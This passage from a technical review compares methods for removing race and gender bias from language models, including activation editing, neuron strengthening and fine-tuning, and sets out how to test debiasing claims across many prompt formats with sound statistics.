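It then divides the difference between the averages by σ, the standard deviation of each coordinate, so that coordinates that vary widely anyway count for less. A tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing the result by its own length gives a direction u of length 1:

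> d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)
>
> u = d / (length of d)

The product r·u, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, measures how far a point lies along u. The target b is the midpoint between the two groups:

> b = (r₊·u + r₋·u) / 2

While the model runs, the method shifts each activation v to that midpoint:

> v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Karvonen and Marks applied this shift at every token and every layer, using each layer's own averages, and subtracted a matching correction for gender.

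An invented example with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (8, 6) for White people and (2, 2) for Black people, and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. Ignoring ε, the scaled difference is (6/2, 4/1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 9.6 and 2.8 along this direction, so the midpoint is 6.2. An applicant whose activation is (7, 6) lies at 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.0, which is 2.8 too high. The edit gives

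> (7, 6) − 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.32, 3.76)

and this point lies at exactly 6.2.

A simpler method deletes the whole component along u. In the example, that would move the applicant to (1.6, −1.2), which is at zero along u and far from both averages. Deletion worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may make it more sensitive to such edits.

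They also found that scaling by σ reduced the loss of general knowledge in the Gemma-3 models. However, scaling makes the edit less complete. In the example, the edited averages are (5.96, 3.28) and (4.04, 4.72). They have the same position along u but are still 2.4 apart, compared with 7.2 before the edit. Without scaling, u would point straight from one average to the other, and the edit would make them identical. A scaled edit can therefore leave some information about race that later layers can use, though the edits at those layers may remove part of it.

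### What the edit did in hiring prompts

The table shows the results with Meta's company details in the prompt, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and positive gaps favour Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap, before and after | Range across instructions, after | Share accepted, before and after | Change in MMLU, points |
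|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | −1.4 to 0.0 | 80%, 79% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | −2.7 to 1.8 | 54%, 67% | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 0.0 to 0.9 | 83%, 87% | −1.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | −3.2 to 1.8 | 40%, 33% | −0.10 |

The study ran the same prompts with and without the edit, which gives the edit a proper baseline that the anti-bias instructions lack. Karvonen and Marks report that the edit typically brought gaps below 1% and always below 2.5%. These figures are averages over four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Under individual instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points in one case and graduates of mostly White colleges by 4.5 points in another. Some of this variation is probably chance. If 20 of the roughly 222 pairs of applications received different decisions, the standard error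 would be about two points.

The effect persisted through large changes in content. With General Motors' details and the rule to accept only the top 10%, the four average racial gaps fell from 2.5–5.7 points to below 0.6. When a college affiliation was the only clue to race, Mistral's gap went from 7.6 points in favour of Black colleges to 1.0 point against them. The directions came from short synthetic scenarios but still worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that they generalise beyond one prompt.

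The experiment did not test other kinds of prompt variation. All the hiring prompts for these models shared one layout and asked for a yes or no, so the results don't show whether the edit works when the model explains its decision. Every prompt also contained an anti-bias instruction, so the results show only what the edit adds to an instruction.

The acceptance rates suggest that the edit had different side effects in different models. In Mistral, it barely changed the rate for White candidates (34% before, 33% after) and lowered the rate for Black candidates from 46% to 33%, as expected from removing an advantage. In Gemma-3 12B, the rates rose from 48% and 59% to 67% for both groups. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap would not by itself raise both rates above 59%.

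Accepting more candidates can shrink a gap without changing how a model treats names, so it may explain part of Gemma-3 12B's improvement. Without the edit, this model's average gap was −0.7 points when it accepted 86% of candidates and 10.3 points when it accepted 54%. Linear interpolation between those results gives a gap of just under 6 points at 67%, the edited model's acceptance rate. The edited model's gap was 0.2 points, so the higher acceptance rate probably accounts for less than half of the reduction.

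Gemma-3 12B lost 3.71 points on MMLU, or about one in twenty of its correct answers. The other models' losses were small. But few MMLU questions depend on knowledge about race or gender, and an overall score can hide a loss on those that do, as Kaneko and colleagues found with older methods. Karvonen and Marks aim to neutralize the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing what the model knows about them, but they did not test whether that knowledge survives.

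### Finding a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan looked for the part of an activation that makes a model decide as if the applicant had a different name. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns this part from pairs of applicants. For example, Gemma 2B admits Scott, who has a grade average of 3.46, but rejects the same profile under the name Deandre. The search takes activations from Scott's application and from another application by Deandre, and looks for a subspace (a set of directions) where swapping the values turns Scott's acceptance into a rejection:

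> edited activation = Scott's values outside the subspace + Deandre's values inside it

Training adjusts the subspace until such swaps reproduce the answers the model gives when the name really changes. Gemma's subspace has 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer. The search worked best at the last token of the prompt, where swaps gave the expected answer for about 85% of new pairs. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figure was at most 74%.

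To debias the model, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average across races. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace of the same size. The table shows bias scores, where 0 is ideal, with the change in acceptance rate in brackets. The rows from "Hiring, admissions subspace" down to "Admissions, list subspace" use a subspace from a different task or prompt.

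| Test | No edit | Race averaging | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 (+5.0) | 0.00 (−55.4) |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 (+2.3) | 0.00 (−64.4) |
| Hiring, admissions subspace | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) |
| Bulleted list, admissions subspace | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) |
| Race stated, admissions subspace | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) |
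| Admissions, list subspace | 10.94 | 6.44 (+2.1) | 11.99 (−42.3) |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 (+1.1) | 1.10 (−51.5) |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 (−12.5) | 0.00 (−69.3) |

On the tasks used to find the subspace, averaging cut Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, with little change in acceptance rates. Llama's bias fell by a third in admissions, but the model now favoured White applicants over Asian ones. In hiring, Llama's bias grew, as the acceptance rate for Asian applicants dropped from 83% to 20% and the rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 85%.

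Deleting Gemma's admissions subspace also reduced bias in hiring, but deleting a random subspace achieved more than two thirds of that reduction. Removing information about race can therefore explain only part of the improvement.

The edit failed when the same admissions details appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence. The bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but the acceptance rate also fell, from about 41% to 4%. The highest possible score at a 4% acceptance rate is about 6.5. The edited model scored roughly half the maximum for its acceptance rate, compared with a fifth before the edit, so its few remaining acceptances depended more on the name than before.

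The change of template, which Nguyen and Tan describe as seemingly innocuous, altered more than the layout. The sentence version told the model to be "very selective" and stated an acceptance rate of 1%, while the list version told it to "consider carefully" and stated a rate of 20%. Either difference could have moved the model's cut-off and made the edit less suitable. The transfer also worked in only one direction. A subspace from the list version reduced bias in the sentence version by 41% and barely changed acceptance. Nguyen and Tan call this asymmetry puzzling and do not explain it.

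### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

Part of the contrast comes from the measures. Karvonen and Marks compare the acceptance rates of two groups, so decisions that change in opposite directions cancel out. If ten applicants succeed only under a White name and ten others only under a Black name, the gap is zero even though the name changed 20 decisions. Nguyen and Tan count every such change. Their edit reduced Gemma's hiring bias by 38% on their own measure, but by 80% on the difference in acceptance rates, which went from 7.5 points in favour of White applicants to 1.5 in favour of Black applicants. But the choice of measure can't explain the collapse in acceptance with the bulleted list.

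A more likely cause of that failure is the data used to find the directions. Karvonen and Marks averaged over every token of many different scenarios, so features of any one template would tend to cancel out. Nguyen and Tan trained the admissions subspace on 2,000 pairs that all used one template, and the search rewarded any subspace that reproduced the model's answers in that template. The subspace could therefore include template-specific information about how the model turns a name into a decision.

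The edits also differ greatly in size. Averaging replaces the values in about a quarter of the dimensions at a layer, at the point where the model is about to answer, and those dimensions may also carry information about qualifications. Random deletion made Gemma reject everybody in both original tasks, which shows how easily such a large change can upset the decision. Affine editing makes changes throughout the model, but only along one direction for race and one for gender at each layer.

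Finally, larger models may represent race more consistently. Nguyen and Tan attribute Llama's poor results to a weaker representation of race. Their models have 2 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 12 to 27 billion in the other study. The two studies have no model in common, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of the method. Running both edits on the same model, with both the sentence and the bulleted list, would help settle the question.

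### Strengthening neurons that recognize bias

Other methods act on individual neurons, the single numbers inside an activation. Most of them weaken neurons that contribute to biased answers. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proposes KnowBias, which instead strengthens neurons that help a model recognize bias.

The method starts with 45 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", where the expected answer is no. It scores each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the probability of the expected answer. It then selects the neurons that score at least 10% of the highest score on enough of the questions. Whenever the model runs, the method multiplies these neurons' activations by 2 in the Llama models and by 3.5 in Qwen-3 4B. Finding the neurons took less than half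 an hour.

Pan and colleagues compared KnowBias with seven earlier methods on BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. They also measured accuracy on four tests of common sense and science. The table gives each method's average bias rank among the eight (1 is best) and its average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The three figures in each cell are for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen-3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For PEFT, BiasEdit and CRISPR, which treat each kind of bias separately, the accuracy figures are for the gender version.

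| Method | What it does | Bias rank | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBias | Strengthens neurons that recognize bias | 1.8, 2.1, 2.3 | +1.4, −2.5, −2.9 |
| Self-debiasing | Prompts the model to revise its answer | 3.3, 4.3, 4.0 | −8.6, −12.6, −11.6 |
| ReGiFT | Trains on reasoning from stronger models | 4.8, 3.9, 3.9 | −6.7, −5.3, −7.6 |
| PEFT | Trains a small share of the parameters | 4.5, 4.3, 3.9 | −16.1, −21.2, −19.9 |
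| BiasEdit | Edits selected weights | 5.0, 5.1, 4.2 | −26.4, −28.8, −16.5 |
| CRISPR | Removes neurons linked to biased answers | 5.1, 5.1, 5.6 | −1.2, −3.4, −1.1 |
| LFTF | Trains the part most linked to bias | 5.9, 5.2, 5.8 | +0.1, −0.1, 0.0 |
| FairSteer | Edits activations that a classifier flags as biased | 5.7, 5.7, 6.4 | +0.8, −0.3, +0.3 |

FairSteer and LFTF barely reduced task accuracy, but they also had some of the worst bias ranks. This is a reason to distrust claims of preserved ability that come without a clear reduction in bias, since a method that hardly changes the model will also preserve its abilities. At the other extreme, the race version of BiasEdit left Llama 3.2 3B with 25.2% accuracy on OpenBookQA, about the same as guessing among four options.

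KnowBias offers the best combination of results in this comparison, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen-3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on all four tests, by 1.5 to 3.8 points. Across the three models, four of the losses were between 4.8% and 5.0% of the original score, just short of the study's 5% threshold for flagging a loss.

The evidence on bias is also weaker than the ranks suggest, because a method can rank higher than the others by beating them by a tiny amount. On ambiguous gender questions, for example, Llama 3.2 3B's BBQ score moved from −0.0066 to −0.0018, and the confidence intervals overlap for about two thirds of their width. The scores on disambiguated questions are hard to interpret. An accurate model should score near zero, because the right answer follows the stereotype in half of these questions. Yet the unedited Qwen-3 4B scored −0.947 on gender, which under BBQ's formula would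 mean that it named the anti-stereotyped person about 97% of the time.

The improvement is clearer on StereoSet. Averaged over both tasks and all three kinds of bias, the combined score icat, where 100 is ideal, rose from 64.1 to 72.7 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 73.0 to 75.7 in Qwen-3 4B and from 63.7 to 73.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the ideal on StereoSet is to have no preference between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations, and moving toward that is not always an improvement. In one item about an Eritrean man, the unedited model gave a probability of 84% to the continuation in which he takes food to a homeless shelter and 11% to the one in which he looks for a car to steal. After the edit, each had a probability of about 50%.

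KnowBias transfers between kinds of bias. Neurons found with questions about race alone raised Llama 3.2 3B's icat for gender on the next-sentence task from 70.0 to 85.5, slightly more than neurons found with questions about gender did. Pan and colleagues repeated the BBQ tests at least ten times, but their main experiments used each benchmark's standard format, so it's unclear from them whether the reduction in bias would hold across the ten BBQ formats that Hida and colleagues used.

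### Fixing neurons just before the output

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* takes the more common approach of disabling neurons that contribute to bias. It acts just before the model's final step, which converts an activation into a probability for each possible next word.

The method starts by finding words that the model strongly associates with a group. It measures this with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is lower when the prediction is more lopsided. Entropy is 1 bit if the model gives "male" and "female" equal probabilities after a word, and about 0.29 bits if it gives one of them 95%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adjectives with the lowest entropy for gender were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

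Forward attribution scores neurons by how much they contribute to a lopsided guess about the group when the prompt contains such a word. Backward attribution reverses the task and scores neurons by how much they make the predicted words differ between groups. Both versions then set the highest-scoring 10% to 40% of neurons to a constant.

On BBQ, backward attribution raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 74.5% and lowered it on disambiguated ones from 91.2% to 89.0%. A fairness prefix in the prompt achieved almost the same gain but lowered disambiguated accuracy further, to 86.1%. Backward attribution also cut the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices on WinoBias from 25.3 points to 1.0. When the models had to identify people's occupations from short biographies, the two versions changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B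 and raised it by 3.5 and 5.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B. The paper includes no test of general knowledge.

It does show how the cost grows with the strength of the edit. The table gives results for forward attribution on StereoSet's gender items in Llama 3.1 8B. Here, the language modeling score is the share of items in which the model picked a meaningful continuation:

| Edit | Stereotype score | Language modeling score |
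|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| 10% of neurons set to 2 | 68.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% set to 2 | 60.9 | 85.9 |
| 40% set to 2 | 47.8 | 70.3 |

A model that picked one of the three continuations at random would score about 67 on language modeling. The strongest edit therefore nearly reached the ideal stereotype score mainly by making the model's choices close to random. The paper also proves a related bound. If B is the bias and y the model's output, then

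> size of the change in B ≤ (steepness of B) × (size of the change in y)

where the steepness is measured at some point between the old output and the new one. Unless the measure of bias is very steep, a large reduction requires a large change in output. The bound does not imply that the change must harm the model, because the output could change only where the bias was.

The weaker edits in the main results depend on careful tuning. The paper tried 20 combinations of share and constant for each kind of bias and chose among them using half of the data. StereoSet has too few religion items to split, so the religion results, which are among the best, come from settings chosen on the test items. Each kind of bias also has its own edit, but a deployed model would have to handle prompts that involve several kinds at once.

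### Training on debiased examples

Fine-tuning changes the weights permanently, so it needs no editing while the model runs. Raj and colleagues trained on 500 biased statements, each followed by a reply that works through one of five psychological interventions, plus 100 ordinary instructions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the replies. Their comparison includes eleven earlier methods, among them BiasEdit, LFTF, FairSteer and backward attribution.

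Training alone reduced bias only modestly and inconsistently. Guided revision produced most of the improvement, so the strongest methods in the comparison still rely on a prompt. Changing the number of solved examples in that prompt made little difference to the trained models. This is some evidence of stability, but varying the number of examples is a much narrower test than changing the instruction or layout.

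Training also reduced kinds of bias that it had not covered, by up to 14.8 points. On reasoning tests, Qwen3.5-27B generally did at least as well after training as before. Changing weights therefore does not always cause losses like the 16 to 29 points from PEFT and BiasEdit, although the two comparisons use different models and partly different tests.

### Prompt variation and cost side by side

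The table gives one result from each study, or two where the models differed sharply. An asterisk marks results obtained with only one prompt format per benchmark.

| Method and model | Prompts tested | Bias, before and after | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine editing, Mistral Small 24B | Four instructions, several contexts | Racial gap: 11.6, −0.6 | MMLU: −0.1 |
| Affine editing, Gemma-3 12B | Four instructions, several contexts | Racial gap: 10.3, 0.2 | MMLU: −3.7 |
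| Race averaging, Gemma 2B | Two tasks, two layouts, race named or implied | Admissions score: 13.5, 5.8 | No general test |
| Race averaging, Llama 3.2 3B | Two tasks, race named or implied | Hiring score: 26.8, 37.8 | No general test |
| KnowBias, Llama 3.1 8B* | Standard format | StereoSet icat: 63.7, 73.6 | Four reasoning tests: −2.9 |
| Backward attribution, Llama 3.1 8B* | Standard format | WinoBias gap: 25.3, 1.0 | Disambiguated BBQ: −2.2 |
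| Training with revision, three models | Zero or one solved example | Best average rank or second best | Reasoning largely unchanged |

Affine editing has the best evidence of working across prompts, but that evidence covers only yes-or-no hiring decisions. The methods tested on the widest range of bias benchmarks have hardly been tested with different prompt wordings.

The accuracy column is also incomplete because most of these tests can't detect over-abstention. MMLU, OpenBookQA, COPA and ARC supply most of the evidence that editing or training preserves ability, but they have no "unknown" option. Over-abstention is a risk for these methods. Li and colleagues found that an activation edit made Qwen2.5-7B answer "unknown" more often even when the context settled the answer, and the Japanese model that Yamamoto and colleagues trained on BBQ lost cultural accuracy.

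## What a test must include to show that debiasing works

An accurate result from one prompt format can still be a poor guide to how a debiasing method performs with another prompt. How much more testing a method needs depends on what its developers claim.

### Three meanings of "reduces bias"

Here, bias means the distance from the ideal score, so a negative debiasing effect is always an improvement. "This method reduces bias" can then mean three things:

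| Claim | Evidence | What it justifies | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one prompt | A negative effect in that format | Using the method with that prompt | A developer whose product always uses the same prompt |
| On average | A negative mean effect over a declared set of formats | Expecting less bias overall, if the set resembles real use | Researchers comparing methods, and providers whose users write their own prompts |
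| In the worst case | A negative effect in every format, or a highest remaining bias below a set limit | Relying on the method under any of the tested formats | Employers, lenders and regulators, for whom one bad format can harm many people |

A method can meet one version of the worst-case claim and fail the other. It could reduce bias in every format but still leave a bias of 30 points in one of them, or it could raise bias from 1 point to 3 in one format but keep it below 5 in all of them.

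The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group formed by nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

### An invented test with five formats

Suppose a team tests a debiasing prompt in five formats and gets these invented bias scores, where zero is ideal:

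| Format | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | −6 |
| B | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| C | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| D | 13 | 8 | −5 |
| E | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Mean | 11.6 | 9.4 | −2.2 |

A report based on format A alone would put the improvement at 6 points, nearly three times the mean. The changes have a standard deviation of 3.96, so the 95% interval for the mean is

> −2.2 ± 2.78 × 3.96/√5 = −2.2 ± 4.9, or about −7.1 to 2.7

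The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the prompt would reduce bias on average in other formats like these. If the mean and spread stayed the same, the team would need about 15 formats for the interval to exclude zero.

This calculation treats the five formats as a random sample from a larger population. If the team makes a claim only about these five, the differences between them no longer add uncertainty. The mean change of −2.2 is then uncertain only because of the choice of questions and random variation in the answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for test questions. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on all similar questions need different intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. NIST recommends that evaluators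 state which one they mean.

The highest bias score, however, rose from 14 to 15. Format A, which had the highest score at first, improved by 6 points, but the prompt increased bias in two other formats. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found a similar change in the worst case in a real test of toxic-comment detection in six languages. One prompt raised accuracy by 6.1 points in Amharic, which had started lowest, but German then became the worst language, so the lowest accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. They recommend reporting both figures.

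### How accuracy changes the verdict

Now suppose the team also measured accuracy. All the changes are in points:

| Format | Bias | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | +12 | −18 |
| B | −4 | +9 | −3 |
| C | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| D | −5 | +15 | −22 |
| E | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean | −2.2 | +7.4 | −8.8 |

Formats A and D reduced bias the most but also lost the most accuracy in disambiguated contexts, which suggests over-abstention. If the team had set a limit in advance of a five-point loss in those contexts, only format B would have met it while reducing bias. Averaging the two kinds of accuracy would hide the problem, because the average falls by only 0.7 points.

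A developer who controls the format could reasonably choose B, but should test it again on new questions, because the good results that led to this choice may be partly due to chance.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

The same problem arises when researchers try many debiasing prompts and report the best one. Suppose 12 prompts have no effect on bias, and their measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best prompt will appear to reduce bias by about 3.3 points.

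Marchenko and Somov compared a starting prompt with 36 alternatives on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that mention groups such as religions or races. They measured accuracy for the group with the worst results. The best prompt raised it by 1.9 points, but chance alone would give the best of 36 such prompts an average gain of 2.7 points. On a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, so that improvement was probably real.

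Even the convincing gains depended on the model. With Gemma 3 12B, four prompts significantly improved accuracy for the group with the lowest initial accuracy. None of these gains held in GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made accuracy significantly worse in at least one of those models. The study measured accuracy rather than stereotyping, but picking the best of several noisy results inflates any kind of score.

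The International Network advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of data and report results on another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For a debiasing prompt, the second set should contain new formats as well as new questions.

### Why breadth helps more than repetition

Gan and colleagues tested how best to spread a fixed number of responses over different prompts. They used the same eight models and 200 statements as in their wording test, now in 18 conditions, which varied the task, the viewpoint, the model's assigned role and the tone. Each condition had 20 templates. The average over all 360 templates served as the reference score for each model. They then drew smaller tests of 200 responses per model from these answers, 10,000 times for each design:

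| How the 200 responses were spread | Mean error, points | Model pairs in the wrong order | Difference between two such tests, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% | 14.36 |
| 200 random pairs of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% | 2.63 |
| 11 or 12 statements in each of the 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% | 2.48 |

Spreading the same number of responses across many conditions cut the error by more than 80%. The error fell gradually, averaging 6.28 points with four conditions and 3.80 with nine. Deliberately covering every condition (stratification) did little better than random selection on the score and slightly worse on the ranking.

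The one-template test already used every statement, so its error came entirely from the choice of template. Asking the same questions again would not have reduced it. In general, if a tester picks prompts at random and spreads the responses evenly over them,

> variance of the result = (variance between prompts / number of prompts) + (variance within a prompt / number of responses)

Sampling more responses to one prompt reduces the error from variation within that prompt, but not the error from differences between prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between prompts and 30 points within a prompt. With 200 responses to one prompt, the typical error is √(10² + 30²/200), or 10.2 points. With 2,000 responses, it is still 10.0 points. Spreading the original 200 responses evenly over 20 prompts reduces it to 3.1 points.

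The experiment somewhat favours the broad designs, because the reference is the average over all conditions. Gan and colleagues did not draw these conditions from records of real use, and they weighted them equally. Results would also vary less across close paraphrases, so a broad design would help less.

They also measured bias scores rather than the effects of debiasing. If a method lowered the score by the same amount under every template, one template would be enough to measure the effect, even if the scores themselves varied widely. Hida and colleagues' tests of debiasing prompts suggest that the effects do vary by format. A tester can remove much of the irrelevant variation by using the same pairs of template and question with and without the method.

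A worst-case claim needs more responses, because each format must have a reliable score. With 11 responses per condition, one changed answer moves the score by 9 points. Marchenko and Somov found a similar problem when they divided the same test examples into ten random groups. The average size of the changes stayed the same, but the number of statistically significant gains fell from 17 to zero.

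### When the answer and the explanation disagree

A test's result can also depend on which part of the response it scores. In a separate experiment, Gan and colleagues required the eight models to choose an answer and explain it. Three models then judged whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype.

The model's choice and explanation disagreed in 34.2% of the 7,959 usable responses. In 31.2%, the model chose the stereotyped answer but gave an explanation that did not endorse the stereotype. In only 3.0%, it did not choose the stereotyped answer but gave an explanation that endorsed the stereotype. Scoring the multiple-choice answers would therefore show much more bias than scoring the explanations in the same responses.

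The explanations don't necessarily reveal the models' underlying views. The prompts offered two answers and no "unknown" option, so even a model that rejected the stereotype had to pick one. A model can also pick a sentence as the more natural of the two without agreeing with it. The required layout also changed the models' choices, which matched those from the original layout in only 61.2% of comparable cases.

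A debiasing method could teach a model to write more careful explanations without changing its choices. It would then appear to work on a free-text test and fail on a multiple-choice one. An evaluation should report the two results separately, because a combined score would hide this difference.

### When another model scores the text

Free-text tests often use another language model as the judge. Hua and colleagues found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such judges made accuracy scores more stable across prompts. But the judge's own errors can distort a debiasing result.

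Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, gave four judges 3,822 responses to questions such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. The judges decided whether each response supported one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typos to about 30% of the words and asked again:

| Judge | Changed from neither to one person | Changed from one person to neither |
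|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

For Llama, the typos raised the share of responses judged one-sided by about six percentage points. When Ryu and colleagues combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation, questions about religion and disability produced the most new one-sided verdicts. The researchers call these verdicts fabricated bias, but they did not check whether the verdicts followed stereotypes or have people confirm that the altered texts kept their meaning.

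Judge errors matter most when their rates change after debiasing. Suppose a method reduces the true share of biased texts from 30% to 20%, and the judge catches 90% of biased texts but also flags 10% of unbiased ones. The measured share falls from 34% to 26%, which slightly understates the improvement. If the method also makes the writing less fluent, and the judge therefore flags 20% of unbiased texts afterwards, the measured share stays at 34% even though the true share fell.

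A judge's verdicts can also vary between repeated runs and with the wording of its prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, and it took 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of getting the same majority verdict as all 50. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Each of these majorities came from only 20 runs, so chance may explain some of the changes.

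*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a larger judge, Qwen3.5-397B, to decide what stance a model took in a conversation. Changing the judge's instructions had a smaller effect here, altering 24 of 300 verdicts (8%), while other judge models disagreed with Qwen3.5-397B on 10% to 23% of verdicts.

Newer judges share only some of the weaknesses of older ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, made irrelevant changes to pairs of answers and counted how many verdicts changed, after subtracting the changes they saw when they repeated the same prompt. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts in five models from 2026, compared with 37% and 21% in two older models. An emotional tone influenced the newer models as much as the older ones. A debiasing method that makes a model's writing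 more apologetic could therefore affect the model's scores through tone alone, although the judges in this study rated quality, not bias.

The International Network recommends checking a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges or scoring guides. Several judges help less if they make the same mistakes, and Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompts that swayed the 2026 judges also tended to sway a different kind of judge, which returns probabilities instead of text. Human checks are therefore hard to replace. In a debiasing test, the sample should include texts from before and after debiasing, and the graders shouldn't know which are which.

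### What official guidance asks for

The UK government's guidance note *LLM Bias* assigns each application a risk level, which determines the tests it needs. Medium-risk applications need BBQ questions, bias scores and monthly automated tests. High-risk applications, such as tools for hiring or lending, also need tests specific to their field, continuous monitoring and evaluation by people from diverse backgrounds. Critical applications also need a monthly external audit. The note recommends blocking any release that exceeds a bias threshold, and recording the trade-offs behind each threshold and who approved them.

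These are sensible requirements, but a developer could meet the BBQ requirement with a single prompt. The note says that bias varies with the type of question and lists open-ended output as a reason to raise the risk level, but it does not require testers to vary the wording. It also says that aggressive debiasing can make a model less helpful, yet it rates the risk from prompt engineering as low. The suffix that made Mistral lose most of its accuracy on disambiguated questions shows that this risk can be high. A release check based on a BBQ bias score therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy on disambiguated questions.

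The International Network's advice covers more of the statistical problems, including repeated trials and separate tuning data. But it is mainly about testing what models can do, and it explicitly excludes tests of how they tend to behave, which would normally include tests of social bias.

### Whether many-prompt tests are worth the trouble

Testing a claim about the average on many prompts doesn't necessarily require more responses, since Gan and colleagues improved accuracy by redistributing the same number. Writing the prompts takes time, but running them can be cheap. Marchenko and Somov spent $89.82 on all their model queries, and their check on a second model cost less than $2.50 per benchmark. Tests of worst-case claims cost more because they need many responses in every format, as do free-text tests that need human graders. It makes sense to reserve both for uses where a hidden failure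 would do serious harm.

Testing with a set of prompts is usually better than testing with one, though either choice is arbitrary. A different set, or a different weighting of the same prompts, could give a different average, and a developer could select formats in which a method happens to work. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows the problem with using a single prompt for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Some published scores were near the top of the range across prompts and others near the bottom, so the default prompt could overstate or understate a model's performance.

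If testers declare their set of prompts, others can at least see what the average covers and recalculate it with different weights. Testers can make the choice of prompts less arbitrary by sampling from real use where privacy allows, and by fixing the set before they see any results. If someone outside the development team wrote some of the formats and kept them hidden until the final test, it would be much harder to choose prompts that favour the method.
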